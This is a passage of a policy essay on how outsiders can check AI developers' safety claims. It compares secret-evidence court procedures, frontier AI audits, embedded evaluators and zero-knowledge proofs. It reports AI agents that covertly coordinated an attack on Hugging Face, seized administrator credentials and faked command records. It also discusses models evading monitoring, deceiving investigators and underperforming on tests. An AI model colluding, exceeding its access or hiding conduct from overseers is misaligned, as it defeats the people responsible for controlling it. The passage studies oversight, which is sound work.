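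AI developers also face an evasion problem that chemical companies never had, because they train models on large amounts of public text, which may include their own safety reports. A future model that learned in detail how its developer monitors it might find it easier to hide what it was doing. The behaviour that Mills's sources described makes this more than a theoretical worry. But Anthropic included an appendix on its internal monitoring in the August report, with a section on the monitoring's limitations, so it evidently thinks a general description is safe.

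None of these reasons applies to the threshold score, the risk ceiling or the log of changes. A developer could reply that a fixed score would be arbitrary while the science of testing is so young, or that staff would be tempted to adjust the tests until the model passed. The first is a reason to revise the score often, and the second is a reason to let someone else run the tests. Neither explains why people should learn what counts as too dangerous only after the company has decided that its model is safe enough.

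## Inspectors who see the evidence on the public's behalf

A developer or government that will not publish its evidence can show it to someone the public trusts, who examines it and reports a conclusion. Courts have the longest experience with this arrangement, because governments often tell them that disclosing evidence would expose a spy or a weapon.

### Special advocates

In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had given Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, no adequate way to contest the secret grounds on which ministers wanted to deport him. Parliament responded the next year by creating the *special advocate*, a barrister with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues on behalf of someone who cannot see it. Later laws extended the role to other cases, including control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects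 without a criminal trial. The procedure has six steps:

1. The government divides its case in two. It gives the "open" part to the suspect and his lawyers, and the "closed" part only to the court and the special advocate.
2. The Attorney General, who is a member of the government, appoints the advocate.
3. She meets the suspect and his lawyers, who tell her what they can about allegations they have only partly seen.
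4. She reads the closed part. From then on she may not discuss the case with the suspect unless the court allows it, and the government learns of any request to do so.
5. She argues that the government should move more of the closed material into the open part.
6. At a hearing without the suspect or his lawyers, she cross-examines the government's witnesses and argues his case.

The fourth step does the most damage. Suppose the closed file places the suspect at a meeting with a bomb-maker in Leeds on 3 May. He may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate cannot ask him where he was. She can look for contradictions within the file, but only he knows whether he has an alibi.

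The European court dealt with this problem in *A v United Kingdom* (February 2009), a case about men whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected international terrorists. The court accepted that the government could keep some evidence secret, but held that each man needed enough information about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. Lawyers call such a summary a *gist*. Five of the men had received specific allegations, such as meetings with named people at stated times and places, and the court found that sufficient. It found a violation for four others. Two of them knew they were accused of raising money for terrorists, but the government kept the evidence linking the money to terrorism secret.

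In June 2009 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the same rule to control orders in *AF (No 3)*. If the open part contains only general assertions and the case depends decisively on the closed part, the hearing is unfair, however strong the closed evidence is. Lord Hoffmann followed the European ruling but thought it was wrong, because in some cases nothing the suspect could say would make a difference. Lord Phillips replied that a judge can seldom be sure of this without hearing the suspect's answer. He added that the public needs to see justice done rather than take it on trust.

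After the ruling, the government had to disclose the gist of its evidence or give up the order. It gave up several orders, including the one against AF. An AI developer, by contrast, can refuse to publish a gist of its safety evidence and still keep using and selling the model.

The special advocates have been among the system's harshest critics. Ian Macdonald, one of the most senior, resigned in 2004 because he felt his role lent false legitimacy to indefinite detention. In 2011 dozens of them told the government in a joint response that closed hearings were inherently unfair. They complained that they had no practical way to call their own expert witnesses, that the government often disclosed material late, and that judges seldom overruled its claims of secrecy. They had read the closed files and were arguing against an expansion of their own work, but they could not support their complaints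 with examples because the examples were secret.

Even so, the advocates have caught mistakes that nobody else could have caught. In 2006 one of them happened to be working on two cases and noticed that the government had given inconsistent accounts of the same false passport. The judges in each case had seen only one account.

### The accident report in *Reynolds*

An inspector is useful only if she examines the evidence. In October 1948 an American B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that disclosure would endanger national security. The trial judge then ordered the Air Force to let him read the report in private. It refused again, and he decided the case in the widows' favour.

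The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), by six votes to three. The majority said judges must decide for themselves whether a claim of secrecy is justified. But if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets, judges should not insist on seeing it, even alone in chambers. None of the justices had read the report. The widows later settled for less than the judge had awarded them.

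The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the dead men found a copy through the internet. It contained very little about the secret equipment, but it described mistakes by the crew and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields meant to prevent engine fires. The families asked the courts to reopen the case, alleging fraud. An appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might honestly have feared that details of the aircraft and its mission would help an enemy.

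The report's release therefore does not prove that the Air Force lied. But a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have given the widows the pages about the heat shields and kept the rest secret. The Supreme Court accepted the Air Force's description of the report without reading the report itself. The public does the same when it accepts a company's word that a redacted passage is too dangerous to print.

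### The proposal for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January before most of the year's incidents, proposes a permanent system of inspection for AI developers. Auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information" would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing information cannot produce well-founded trust on its own, because many details should stay secret and the rest need an expert to interpret them.

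Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor's conclusion depends on the company's honesty. At level 1, the best current industry practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly. At level 4, they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

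No auditor can yet give the public an assurance that would hold even if the developer were determined to deceive. Current audits can still be useful, because most errors in risk reports are probably honest mistakes. An auditor who states her level of assurance tells readers which kinds of failure she would have missed, and few assessors now do this as plainly.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true. This matters because AI developers replace their models every few months. METR's November verdict on Anthropic, for example, covered only the models of mid-July. To protect auditors' independence, the proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms.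 Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI developers and would gain influence under such a system. That is a reason to read the proposal critically, though it would also hold auditors to strict rules.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to non-public information. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company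 computers, and would publish their conclusions without Anthropic editing them. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment.

The companies then had to turn the promise into contracts. In October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The two sources said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though another source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. The companies had also discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An existing contract that Reuters saw can stop an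 evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe *all* of its discussions, so the description may have been accurate for some. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but it would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

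Evaluators had already set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, according to Reuters. They also say that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

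The request for protection soon seemed well founded. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the employees shared. But colleagues who believe the two men's account will be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, whether or not it is true.

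On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show that their tasks differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
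| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run only; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

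The Apollo agreement's terms on editorial control are close to what Amodei had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal.

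OpenAI gave assessors much less access than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but pointed out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

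Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic also gave METR the access it used for the November assessment. In his second essay that month, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. Such a law would matter more than the wording of any single contract, because a company can decline to renew a contract with an evaluator who causes trouble.

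### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed public account of such an inspection. It describes how the three investigated the attack on Hugging Face in July and what they found. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that act on their own, on a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 of them, which should have had no contact with one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

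OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. It gave them about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample over-represents the agents that attacked, so it is a poor guide to what the rest were doing. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for agents that used the main message board.

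The extra data changed their understanding. They had thought, for instance, that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a less accurate report, and neither they nor their readers would have known about the mistake.

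They also tested whether the data were complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking in their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI could hardly have withheld many transcripts from agents that posted there without leaving messages that matched no agent. The check cannot detect agents that never posted, and OpenAI supplied both sets of data, but it gave them some evidence of completeness beyond OpenAI's word.

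The agents may have tampered with the record. By 13 July they had administrator credentials for the system that held the message board, which OpenAI did not copy until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents made extensive changes to the board, but cannot rule this out. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, though all the fakes the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot.

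The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process, so they handed most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents produced more than a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues admit that they might not have detected it if the model had lied to them. Anyone who trusts the report is therefore partly trusting a model that was made by the company under inspection and whose own conduct was in question.

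OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It let the authors quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, whereas their private report to the company included more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets. These paraphrases are gists that tell readers what an agent was thinking without revealing the exact wording. A statement on the first page says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

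The inspectors' scope was narrower than their access. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what had happened, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover what people exposed to the next model would most want to know, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were any good. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is unproven, and the inspectors' report, given its scope, could not have confirmed or refuted it.

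Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with developers, and that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this pressure affected their judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

An evaluator can feel this pressure without being greedy or timid. If a harsh report means she never gets in again, the public loses everything she would have found later. A public-spirited evaluator therefore has a reason to soften her language, and may sometimes be right to do so, but readers cannot tell how much she has softened it. The footnote makes the authors more believable, because people who wanted to hide such pressure would have left it out. It also gives readers reason to suspect that the facts were somewhat worse than the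 report's tone suggests. Evaluators with a legal right of entry would not face this choice.

### When people have reason to defer

In the earlier example of a developer and an outside checker, the checker's approval was worth more because she seldom gave it to an unsafe system. Her warning about an unsafe system reaches the public only if four things happen. Signs of the danger must be somewhere in the material she sees. She must recognise them. She must be willing to report them. And the warning must survive publication. Suppose the chances are 80, 80, 90 and 90 per cent, each assuming that the previous steps have gone well. The chance that the public hears the warning is then

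0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52

An unsafe system would get a clean report about 48 per cent of the time, even though no single step looks especially weak. A second, fully independent inspector would cut this to about 23 per cent. But if the developer showed both inspectors the same selection of files, the figure would be about 30 per cent. Adding more inspectors who saw the same files could not bring it below 20 per cent, because one time in five the files contain no sign of the danger.

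People who cannot see the evidence therefore have reason to defer to an inspector who is competent, has full access, does not depend on the developer for selection or pay, and can publish her conclusions and say what is missing. They also need more than one inspector. The AI arrangements meet these conditions very unevenly.

METR and Apollo are probably as competent as anyone, but the science they rely on is weak. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the problem gets worse when many agents act together, and called the situation "a mess". Even the best inspector may be unable to tell whether a model is safe. If so, she should report that nobody knows, and the public should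 not take this as approval.

A gist can make up for some of what an inspector doesn't know. Unlike some terrorism suspects, people exposed to an AI risk rarely have an alibi to offer, but some are virologists, network engineers or former employees. If a developer publishes its main claims, how it thinks a catastrophe could happen and what results would change its mind, these people can tell the inspector what the developer has overlooked. She should also be free to ask them general questions after seeing the secret material, which special advocates can hardly ever do.

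The promises and the contracts differ most on full access. METR argued in October that independent evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Under the November terms, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI's concern about Slack is fair, since staff also discuss private and commercial matters there, and it could let assessors search for messages on a stated subject instead of reading everything. But a developer that selects the files, employees and questions has a great deal of control over what the assessors conclude, as Sagar warned about governments.

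Independent selection and pay are the furthest from being met. Anthropic chose Accenture, pays it directly, and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide. The evaluators' letter opposed this kind of tie. A report that embarrassed Anthropic could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation contract is worth, though its staff may still do excellent work. OpenAI picked its four assessors and in many cases can approve each member of their teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The blogger thezvi thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for the company.

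METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators used all of it for the analysis, so they did not profit. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work, and raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits. An investigator who needs a company's models to analyze its records depends on that company even without being paid.

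Governments could fix much of this by charging developers a levy that goes into a common fund and having a public body assign the inspectors. Legally required audits, like those Illinois legislators have considered, would also mean that evaluators no longer needed an invitation. Some conflicts of interest would remain even with the levy, because the few people who understand frontier models often have friends or former colleagues at the companies, or go on to work there.

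Freedom to publish has improved most since the talks in October. Apollo can report unfavourable findings and describe the effect of redactions, and METR had a similar right in its November assessment of Anthropic. But Anthropic may still approve or reject reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, so a reader of a favourable report cannot tell whether the evaluator found no problems or Anthropic rejected an earlier draft. Transluce also cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to test.

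OpenAI has four assessors, but they mostly examine different things. If Apollo wrongly concludes that OpenAI would notice a model working against it, Transluce's study of the test suite might not expose the mistake. For the most important claims, two teams should answer the same question separately, then compare answers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks legislators for only "at least one qualified independent evaluator". The companies suggest barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent discoveries like the one about the passport, which depended on one advocate having read two files. A regulator's own staff could compare two companies' files without working for either.

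All these inspectors are also supposed to be neutral, whereas a special advocate has to argue one side. A developer could assign at least one of them to argue against its safety argument, like the red team Ord suggested for the Manhattan Project. A neutral evaluator who finds the evidence ambiguous may reasonably say so and stop, but an advocate would keep looking for a test that might refute the safety argument.

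How far to defer to an inspector depends on the question as well as the inspector. The report on the Hugging Face attack gives good grounds for believing its account of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, because the investigators checked the data in several ways and listed the remaining gaps. It gives almost no grounds for believing that OpenAI's next model is safe, and does not claim to. A company that cites an inspection as a general endorsement asks people to defer on questions the inspector never examined.

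### Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so it could replace some of the trust placed in an inspector. Cryptographers invented such proofs in the 1980s, and in 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a way to apply the idea to nuclear warheads. A disarmament treaty may require inspectors to confirm that an object awaiting destruction is a real warhead, but the host country will not let them see the warhead's design, and nobody should want the design to spread.

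The inspectors need a template, which is a warhead they already accept as genuine, for example because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. The host sends a beam of neutrons through the template and through the object being inspected, and a grid of detectors behind each counts the neutrons that get through. The raw counts would reveal the shape and materials inside, so the host secretly loads each detector in advance with enough counts that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

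Suppose the target count for each detector is 10,000. Where a genuine warhead lets through 3,000 neutrons, the host preloads 7,000, and where it lets through 1,200, the host preloads 8,800. Every detector then reads about 10,000, and the inspectors see a blank picture. If a fake lets through 3,900 neutrons at the first point, the detector there will read about 10,900. The inspectors will notice, because random variation is only about 100, the square root of 10,000.

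The host might try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit the fake, so the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object. If the set made for the fake ends up behind the template, the picture is not blank. A cheat has a one in two chance of passing each round, and so about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the method in a laboratory, using metal cubes in place of warheads.

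A developer could in principle do something similar by publishing digital fingerprints of a model and a secret test, then proving that the model scored below a stated limit on the test without revealing either. Nobody could accuse the developer of changing the model or the test afterwards, and no inspector would have to learn the secrets. This would be especially useful between rival companies or states, which may not agree on an inspector.

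Even a perfect proof would leave the hardest questions open. A match with the template does not show that the template is genuine or that the country has no other warheads hidden elsewhere. Similarly, a proof about one model does not rule out a more dangerous model that the company has not declared. It also cannot show that the test measures the danger, or that the model did not hold back because it recognised a test. Inspectors at least agree on what a genuine warhead is, whereas no AI developer has a template model that everyone accepts as safe. The limit itself would still need a public defence.
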